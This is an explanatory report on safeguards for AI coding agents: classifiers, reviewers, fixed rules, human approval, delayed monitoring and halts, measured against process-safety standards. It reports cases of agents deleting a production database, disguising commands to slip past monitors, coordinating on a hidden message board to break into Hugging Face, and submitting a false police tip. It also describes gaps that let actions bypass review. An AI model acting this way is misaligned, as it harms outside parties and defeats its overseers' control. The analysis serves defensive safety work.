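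Wu and colleagues designed the 102 tasks to expose this weakness, so 62.7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. A trial run is also less useful for a command that deletes data at a cloud provider, as at PocketOS, because restoring a snapshot can't undo changes outside the workspace. Disconnecting the network would prevent the deletion, but the reviewer would then learn only that the command had tried to contact the provider.

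Anthropic has since given its classifier some facts of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in a code repository runs, Claude Code checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier also checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository, since a command that is routine with a private repository can leak code with a public one.

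### Danger recognised, consent misread

Anthropic tested auto mode in March on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second was real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was synthetic attempts to leak data, which Anthropic generated.

| Test set | Cases | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
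|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The reasoning stage cuts false stops from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, as Anthropic intended. It also causes most of the misses on overeager actions, so more are missed in deciding than in detecting. The quick filter flags about 93% of these actions, and the reasoning stage upholds about 89% of those flags, which leaves 83% blocked.

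In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user might have written "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

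Under the current documentation, a user consents to an action only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Writing "you can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers a single action. These rules define what the classifier should look for, but a language model still has to apply them to what the user wrote.

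The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses out of 52. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In the earlier example, with 12 attempted deletions a year and backups that fail 5% of the time, a 17% miss rate would mean one permanent loss every ten years. Across the interval, that would range from one every six years to one every 18.

The interval covers only chance variation. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to overlook those, its real miss rate is higher than 17%.

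*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on harder cases, found a far worse result. It used 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose target, scope or risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, and 36.8% of all the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

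Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between 81% and 17% to the different workload and do not regard the results as contradictory. Their requests concentrate on the cases where consent is hardest to judge, which is where Anthropic also found most of its errors. Auto mode has a separate problem with coverage. On clean-up tasks, it missed 92.9% of dangerous actions, because agents that lacked the usual command-line tool edited the underlying files to get the same effect. According to the current documentation, auto mode sends edits of certain sensitive files, including the agent's own settings, to the classifier, but most project files remain exempt.

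Anthropic's August update reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and let through about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had used to make it. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

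The update also describes hard denials, which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Because consent makes no difference for these actions, the classifier can't make its most common mistake, which is misjudging consent. But according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the rules are written in prose that the classifier interprets. It still has to recognise that a command sends out secrets, so a hard denial isn't guaranteed to block every such command.

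Auto mode has stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors running training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked that too. These cases show that a classifier can flag and block unsafe actions in a live system, but they don't show how often it fails.

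The current default rules would also cover the deletion at PocketOS, since they require the classifier to block the deletion of a database or similar resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, a different product, so auto mode never reviewed its command.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits that the user's computer enforces on the agent's commands. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. To do more, it has to ask for permission, and Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

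*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions.

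Auto-review's reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it normally reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their output, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything. It could therefore check whether "abc123" is a real job, but a persuasive comment from the agent or a misleading file could also influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic measured their systems on different test sets, so their results don't show which design is better.

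If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn. This limit works as a trip, like the one in auto mode.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of synthetic actions that followed planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. This rate drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many cases these percentages are based on.

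The seven denials in the snapshot don't show how accurate the reviewer is, because OpenAI does not report how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. A reviewer that approves 99% of requests could be right every time if almost all the requests are harmless, or it could be missing most of the dangerous ones.

Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide "deterministic guarantees", and they warn against relying on Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not apply. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, including reading the model's reasoning.

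### The miss rates as risk reduction factors

The table converts the miss rates into risk reduction factors, which hold only if real dangerous actions resemble those in the test set and all of them reach the classifier.

| Classifier and test | Missed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 1.2 |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 17% | 5.9 |
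| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks after the August update | 7% | 14 |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 17.5 |

The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, requires a risk reduction factor above 10. Auto mode's factor on real overeager actions is only 5.9, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 11. Auto-review's is 10.3, which is too close to the threshold to be sure it qualifies. Even if OpenAI had tested 1,000 cases, chance variation alone would leave a range of about 8.6 to 12.5. A plant could not claim a factor above 10 for either system anyway, because neither follows the standard.

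A sixfold or tenfold reduction is still useful, because an agent that would otherwise cause ten serious accidents would cause one or two. In an experiment with 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters planted, far more than the testers did. But a company that needs a hundredfold reduction can't get it from either classifier alone.

The test sets limit how far anyone can rely on these numbers. Auto mode's factor ranges from 1.2 to 17.5 depending on the test, so the choice of test matters more than the difference between the two products. The real overeager actions were about three times as likely to get through as the synthetic leaks, perhaps because it is usually clear that a user didn't consent to an agent sending passwords to a stranger. Auto-review's 90.3% comes from synthetic cases and might be lower on real ones.

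Actions that skip review get no protection from the classifier, and a few of them can outweigh its accuracy. If a fraction u of dangerous actions never reaches a classifier that misses a fraction m of the rest, then:

overall miss rate = u + (1 − u)m

If 10% of dangerous actions skip review, Auto mode's factor falls from 5.9 to 4.0 and Auto-review's from 10.3 to 5.3. At that rate, even a perfect classifier could not exceed a factor of 10.

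In the snapshot of Codex, 93% of actions skipped review, but those actions did not necessarily carry 93% of the danger. The sandbox prevents the agent from sending data over the network or changing files outside the project folder, whatever the model outputs, but it does not stop a command from deleting files in that folder. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would have happened inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer.

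### Stopping an answer midway

Similar classifiers screen the text that a chatbot writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates examples from a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer.

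The answer classifier works while the model is writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Anthropic trains the classifier to predict the label of the whole answer from every partial version of it, so the classifier can learn to recognise that an answer will be harmful before the dangerous details appear.

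The classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. The model already refused 14% without help, so a fair measure of the classifiers counts only the attempts that got past the model. The classifiers missed about 5% of those (4.4 ÷ 86), a risk reduction factor of about 20. With the classifiers, the system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation.

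In an early version, an error in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier flagged harmful text. Sharma and colleagues found the error while investigating an apparent jailbreak in which the classifier had flagged the text correctly. As at Salem, the mechanism failed to act on a valid signal.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduces both drawbacks. It replaces the separate checks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. This classifier alone needed about 50% more computation than the original pair. The system therefore screens all traffic with a smaller classifier first, which passed only about 10% on to the larger one. The smaller classifier can be overcautious, like auto mode's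 quick filter, because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final version screens with a probe, a simple calculation on internal signals that the model already produces as it writes, so the probe adds very little computation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system increases computation by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Adversarial testers also found fewer serious weaknesses in it than in earlier versions.

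The probe may share the model's weaknesses because it reads the same network that writes the answer. If the model internally represents a dangerous request as harmless, the probe may let it through, and the larger classifier will never examine it. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers detect different signs of harm, and their second stage combines the two, but this helps only with exchanges that the first probe flags.

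When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user keeps whatever has already appeared but gets no more. An agent's command is easier to stop completely, since the surrounding software normally waits for the whole command before it runs anything. In both cases, the check has to finish in time. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its most thorough safety classifier asynchronously, alongside the model, to avoid delays, so a verdict can arrive after the user has read the answer.

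### Fixed rules at the tool boundary

Symbolic guardrails apply explicit rules instead of a model's judgement. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that works with 14 agent frameworks. The guardrail extracts all the text in a tool call, including text in nested data, and searches it for 22 patterns, such as database commands hidden inside an ordinary query. It then applies the company's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

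AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries whose use of "or" resembled an attack. The typical check took 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model often needs between one and thirty seconds to respond. Having no misses in 48 attacks supports, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 6%, or a risk reduction factor above 16. But Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from known techniques and acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. AEGIS also can't stop tool calls that bypass it.

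Both coding agents have fixed rules alongside their classifiers. In Codex, a rule can allow, forbid or require approval for commands that begin in a certain way. *Harness Engineering* points out that a rule's author can include examples of commands the rule should and should not match, and Codex checks these whenever it loads the rule, so a mistake can show up before the agent runs. In Claude Code, a program applies deny rules before the classifier gets the command, and Anthropic recommends them for actions that must never happen. The classifier will also enforce an instruction the user gives in conversation, such as "don't push", but unlike a deny rule, that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

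Fixed rules do not depend on reading consent correctly, and they produce the same result for the same request every time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind a fixed external gate, which denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, an agent tried seven times to purge a calendar system. It used every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused each attempt. A classifier that misses some such requests might have let one through.

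Fixed rules apply only to the cases their author described. In Claude Code, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" does not match the same operation if the agent puts an option between the two words. A rule that searches a command's text also can't detect a deletion inside a script that the command runs. Wu and colleagues found the same gap in text-based classifiers.

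Enforcing the rule at the service the agent is trying to change can solve part of this problem. The gate that blocked the calendar purge checked requests to the calendar service, so it did not matter how the agent had written the command or which script had sent it. A rule against deletions by the agent's account has the same advantage if the production database itself enforces it.

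## Alerts that a person must act on

Many monitors, unlike a database that refuses every delete command, depend on a person to act on their alerts. Someone has to notice the alert, work out what it means and stop the agent before the harm occurs. Process safety engineers treat the alarm and the person as one safeguard and have rules for how much protection to assume it provides.

### When an alarm counts as a protection layer

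An analyst can credit a tank's high-level alarm and the operator's response as a single protection layer if several conditions hold. The alarm must have its own sensor and mean only one thing. The operator must have a written response to it, have practised that response, and not be busy with another emergency. There must also be enough time to close the inlet valve before the tank overflows.

INERIS, France's institute for industrial risks, published its method for judging such responses in *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009). The analyst first checks independence, feasibility and response time, and only then evaluates how reliably a person can obtain the information, diagnose the problem and perform the action. An operator who can't reach the valve in time therefore gets no credit, however skilled. Similarly, a 2005 French decree lets a company count a safeguard only if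 it is effective, tested and maintained, and works fast enough for the event it has to control.

An alarm that meets the conditions usually gets a failure probability of 0.1, which is a risk reduction factor of 10. IEC 61511 also caps risk reduction at 10 for functions that run through the ordinary control system, as many alarms do. French inspectors use a scale of confidence levels, where level 1 means roughly a tenfold reduction. According to INERIS, the inspectors normally allow at most level 1 for a response by the process operator, and at most level 2 when another person makes a second check. An operator acting alone can qualify for level 2 under INERIS's own method, so the inspectors' cap reflects caution rather than a measured limit of human performance.

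The condition on timing is easy to write down:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < available time

Each term includes waiting. Detection includes the time before the monitor examines the action, the decision includes the time the alert sits unread, and the stop includes the time it takes to find the right process or password. The operators at Salem tripped the reactor about 30 seconds after the automatic system failed, which was soon enough. The Uber car in Tempe alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so a person would have had to read an alert, understand it and revoke the agent's access in less time than that.

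A backlog of alerts can use up the time available to act, even if the monitor is fast. Suppose a monitor raises 40 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to check. That is ten hours of work, so a single reviewer on an eight-hour shift falls two hours further behind every day. After five days, a new alert waits more than a full shift before anyone reads it. Fewer false alarms or a second reviewer would shorten that wait, but a faster monitor would not.

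### Asking a person to approve every command

Some products avoid the timing problem by asking the user to approve a risky command and running nothing until they do. The user can take as long as they like, so the protection depends almost entirely on whether they make the right decision.

Anthropic tested those decisions before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

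Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat throughout.

Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other let through, which gives the full breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
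|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so they reduced risk by a factor of only about 1.2. An analyst who treated them like trained plant operators would have assumed a factor of 10. In the earlier example, with 12 attempted deletions a year and backups that fail 5% of the time, users with the same miss rate would reduce the expected losses only from 0.6 to 0.52 a year. A classifier that blocked 89% of the attempts would reduce them to about 0.07.

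Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would also have added very little. The testers stopped 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder to recognise as dangerous, so people missed more of them too. Using both checks would have raised the risk reduction factor only from 9.1 to 9.6.

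Part of the reason is that a permission prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong, whereas a plant alarm sounds when a reading is abnormal. A user who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that approving is nearly always right. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but the difference suggests that people review a few substantial decisions more carefully than many small ones.

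The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. But people who know someone is evaluating them may pay more attention than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

Data from real use show a smaller difference in the same direction. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people may have used auto mode for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

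Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This does not contradict the study, which measured how people respond to one dangerous prompt among many routine ones. A developer who gets two requests a month, each about the production database, might do far better, but the study did not test this.

### Reviewing sessions after they finish

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A language model, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews everything the agent read and did, including its hidden reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's completion. It sends the more serious cases to people. The system covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest comes from custom or local setups.

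The monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. It found agents that disguised commands to get them past other monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any real cases of sabotage or scheming.

A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions is fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, so staff can read each alert carefully, unlike a user who faces 50 prompts in an afternoon. The low number doesn't show how much the monitor misses. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, plus further cases. This is reassuring, but it isn't a demanding test because employees report only what they happen to notice. The monitor may also share blind spots with agents built on the same model, although OpenAI also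 uses other models, some of them older, to review the sessions.

The 30 minutes start when the session ends, not when the agent does something wrong. If an agent uploads a confidential file in the first hour of a ten-hour session, the review may come nine and a half hours after the upload, and a person still has to read the alert. The delay grows as sessions get longer, even if the monitor is just as fast.

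Half an hour is too slow to stop a deletion, a payment or an email, all of which finish in seconds. It may still be enough to prevent later harm from a completed action. Staff can replace a leaked password before anyone uses it, or take down a file before many people download it. During Anthropic's security tests, for instance, it took about an hour for 15 real systems to run the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. An alert halfway through that hour might have spared some of them. Delayed review is also fast enough for harms that build up over several sessions, such as an agent collecting passwords it has no reason to hold.

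### Two weeks of warning at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit security flaws, and hoped to find the answers on Hugging Face's servers. They were supposed to work separately but had turned a shared software service into a message board. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour with two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13.

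OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August, and it dates each warning relative to July 11, when agents first obtained secret credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | Warning | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the board's significance | About six weeks before |
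| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | 14 days before |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after the shared service failed | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 | 6 days before |
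| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked it to the break-in the next day | 8 days after |

The monitoring worked on June 27. A genuine alert reached people, who correctly identified its source. The layer failed because they decided to let the run continue, although they had the means to stop it and two weeks to do so.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons, but ExploitGym probably made the alert hard to interpret. In most systems, a program that scans the network is a sign of trouble. During a test of hacking ability, some such behaviour is expected, and responders might easily have taken the alert as evidence that the test was working. A high-level alarm on a tank is much less likely to be misread in this way. The alert would have been clearer if it had distinguished attacks on the test's own targets from attacks on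 OpenAI's network.

Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in. Other agents used the message board too, and OpenAI's stronger measures of July 5 and 6 kept the agents off the internet for only about two days. They were back online by July 8 and soon had a new message board. To be confident of preventing the attack, OpenAI would have had to suspend all such tests until it understood what the agents were doing. It noticed an intrusion and fixed the flaw it had found, but it resumed testing before its incident leaders understood that the agents were working together. The staff at Salem made a comparable mistake when they restarted the reactor three days after the first breaker failure, which they had not noticed.

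Some of the agents recognised what was happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, which described the activity on the board as "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." In the cases OpenAI describes, such agents withdrew or objected on the message board, so their objections reached other agents rather than staff. Another agent realised that its planned attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but continued once a different agent posted "GO". A tool for reporting problems to a person might have turned some of these doubts into alerts, as it did in Gomez's experiments with faulty programming tests, but someone would still have had to act on them.

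### Would better monitoring have changed the outcome?

OpenAI did not run its product safeguards on these tests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It later ran Codex's Auto-review on a sample of sessions from the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that this classifier would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about the monitors that read its models' reasoning, which did not cover these tests either. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

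A page one day ahead would also have given less notice than the June 27 alert, which came 14 days ahead and did not lead to a stop. The new page might be more persuasive, because it could show staff an agent's own statement that it was attacking another company. But staff would still have to decide whether to order a stop, so OpenAI's changes to its procedures may matter more than its changes to the monitors.

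OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning behaviour. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

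Under the 30-minute rule, a run pauses unless someone can show that there is no reason to pause it, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Staff had confirmed that agents were misusing a shared service, so the June alert was not a false positive. If the company had rated the alert as severe, the rule would have called for a pause even if responders thought the activity harmless. But the rule depends on that rating, and staff who consider hacking normal during a hacking test may also rate the alert low.

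Under the new procedure, a pause begins about an hour after the monitor surfaces a problem if notification and decision each take the full 30 minutes. In the Hugging Face attack, agents shared 14 working credentials on the message board on July 10 and extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers about 19 hours later. A page triggered by the shared credentials would have left ample time to pause the agents before the theft. A page triggered by the theft would have come too late to keep the secrets from spreading, because the agents posted them to the board within 26 minutes. It would still have come in time to prevent most of the damage, because the agents did not run their first command on the servers until more than 11 hours after the theft, and they took up to 13 hours more to gain administrative access to several groups of servers.

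This calculation leaves out the considerable time it took to stop the agents. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models by July 23, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on July 29. The company is now developing tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once, which would shorten this stage in future incidents.

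Under this rule, however, each false alarm that staff can't dismiss in half an hour will interrupt an experiment, and researchers who lose work this way may press for a higher threshold. The pause also depends on people following the rule. OpenAI is building a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown when problems are severe. That would remove the person from this layer and turn the alert into a trip.

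### A false police tip that went unnoticed

At OpenAI, warnings came early, but people did not do enough in response. In an Anthropic test, nobody received a warning until long after the event.

In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The model filled in the form and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the page contained no description.

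The police date the tip to July 18. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, which would mean it went unnoticed for 72 days. The police publicly criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

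Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 without naming the police department. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case with others, including some in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its models' earlier intrusions into other companies' systems.

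The tip did little harm because the police system flagged it as spam and nobody passed it on to detectives. The spam filter was not there to guard against Claude, and a more convincing tip might have got past it.

A clear rule against submitting forms could have prevented the submission, but an alert could not have, because the submission was complete as soon as the model sent the form. An alert could still have limited the damage, most of which a false tip does over the following hours or days, when detectives spend time on it or question an innocent person. If a monitor had reviewed the session within 30 minutes, Anthropic could have asked the police to discard the tip that night. After 72 days, a detective who believed the tip would probably have acted on it already.

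Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny. Similarly, a plant stops filling a tank when the level alarm is broken. Turning off access removes the opportunity for harm while nobody can rely on the monitoring, but it also prevents tests that need real websites.

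### What delayed review does well

These cases reflect poorly on monitoring after the fact, but each was discovered because someone later examined alerts or logs. Companies also have good reasons to keep such monitoring alongside a classifier that blocks actions.

A delayed monitor can review a whole session, while a blocking classifier assesses one action at a time. Many harmful projects consist of steps that look innocent individually. During the Hugging Face incident, the first website that agents reached in July was a public page listing software bugs. A classifier would have little reason to block such a visit, since an agent might have a good reason to make it. A reviewer with the full record can see that the visit is suspicious if the agent had no permission to use the internet and later left instructions for other agents. When behaviour is spread over several agents, the reviewer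 needs to see their sessions side by side, because each may contain only a small part of the plan.

Delayed review also doesn't hold up harmless work, so a developer can use a slower and more thorough model, or have several models read the same session. Because a false alarm takes a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the agent, the developer can set the monitor to flag more cases than would be tolerable if each flag stopped the work.

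Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search too large for people to do alone. Anthropic had already disclosed three intrusions by Claude models when it found a fourth in August 2026. It then broadened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known intrusions again and no others as serious.

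The fourth intrusion, which took place in January 2026, also shows how delayed review can fail. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access, but missed the set that contained this one. Anthropic came across that set only while preparing transcripts to share with METR. The model that reads the transcripts could not have raised an alert about this session, however accurate it was, because nobody had given it the transcript.

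When harm accumulates, the damage is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the response time. Suppose an agent wrongly copies 100 customer records an hour from a database of 50,000. If staff stop it after an hour, it has copied 100 records. After a day it has copied 2,400, and after three weeks, the whole database. An analyst can credit the alert with preventing the larger losses, though not the first, if staff have shown that they respond quickly enough. The analyst can't count the same alert as a layer of protection against a deletion that finishes in nine seconds, because staff can't respond in time.

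Even then, the record can help developers train safer models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used monitors to review millions of past training and evaluation sessions. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task during one training run that contributed to the research model. This sometimes earned them a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. A review during that run might have led staff to correct the rewards before the model attempted ExploitGym. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

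Like the benefit of self-critique, this benefit counts as fewer dangerous attempts in the risk calculation. A company can measure it by comparing the number of dangerous attempts before and after a change in training.

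## What a halt can and cannot prevent

Automatic shutdown, which OpenAI eventually wants for severe alerts, stops an agent without waiting for a person. It doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause damage.

### Four kinds of halt

A monitor with authority to halt can refuse a single action, suspend the agent's session, cut its permissions or hand control to a backup.

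| Halt | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | The proposed command | The agent keeps its plan and its permissions, and can try another route |
| Suspending the session | The agent's next steps | Finished changes remain, and commands already sent may still take effect |
| Cutting permissions | Every new command that needs the revoked access, even if the agent's process is still running | Finished changes remain, and other software that uses the same password stops working |
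| Switching to a backup controller | The agent's control of the system | The system keeps running, usually less efficiently, and now depends on the backup |

A system can use the mildest response that fits the problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a care robot that must visit three rooms. If one room is closed for a clinical procedure, a safety layer blocks that visit and lets the robot make the others. If conditions get worse, the layer can restrict the robot's actions, hand control to a person or bring the robot to a "minimal risk condition".

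A suspension may not stop all of an agent's actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how six open-source agent frameworks handle pauses, rejections, cancellations and timeouts. In five of them, a developer can require a person's approval before an action runs. But an agent may issue two actions in the same step, such as a refund that needs approval and an email that tells the customer about it. All five frameworks held the first action but ran the second while they waited, so the customer would get the email even if the person then rejected the refund.

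Khan generated 1,000 random workflows on one framework, LangGraph. While the workflows were paused, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause ran, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. Cancelling a run was also unreliable. In every framework, at least one kind of tool could finish its work after the caller had received confirmation of the cancellation.

Khan designed these tests to expose the gaps, so they don't show how often the gaps cause harm. When live models drove the frameworks, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more natural customer-service benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, and the problem did not surface. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until it has permission to run, which adds about a millisecond per change. The gate works only if the agent has no other path to the outside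 world.

### Safe states

A safe state is one in which a system can remain after a stop without causing harm. A chatbot is nearly always in a safe state when a classifier cuts off its answer, because the user can ask again and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An exception would be an answer that gives a dose of medicine but breaks off before the warning, though a notice that the text is incomplete would reduce the danger.

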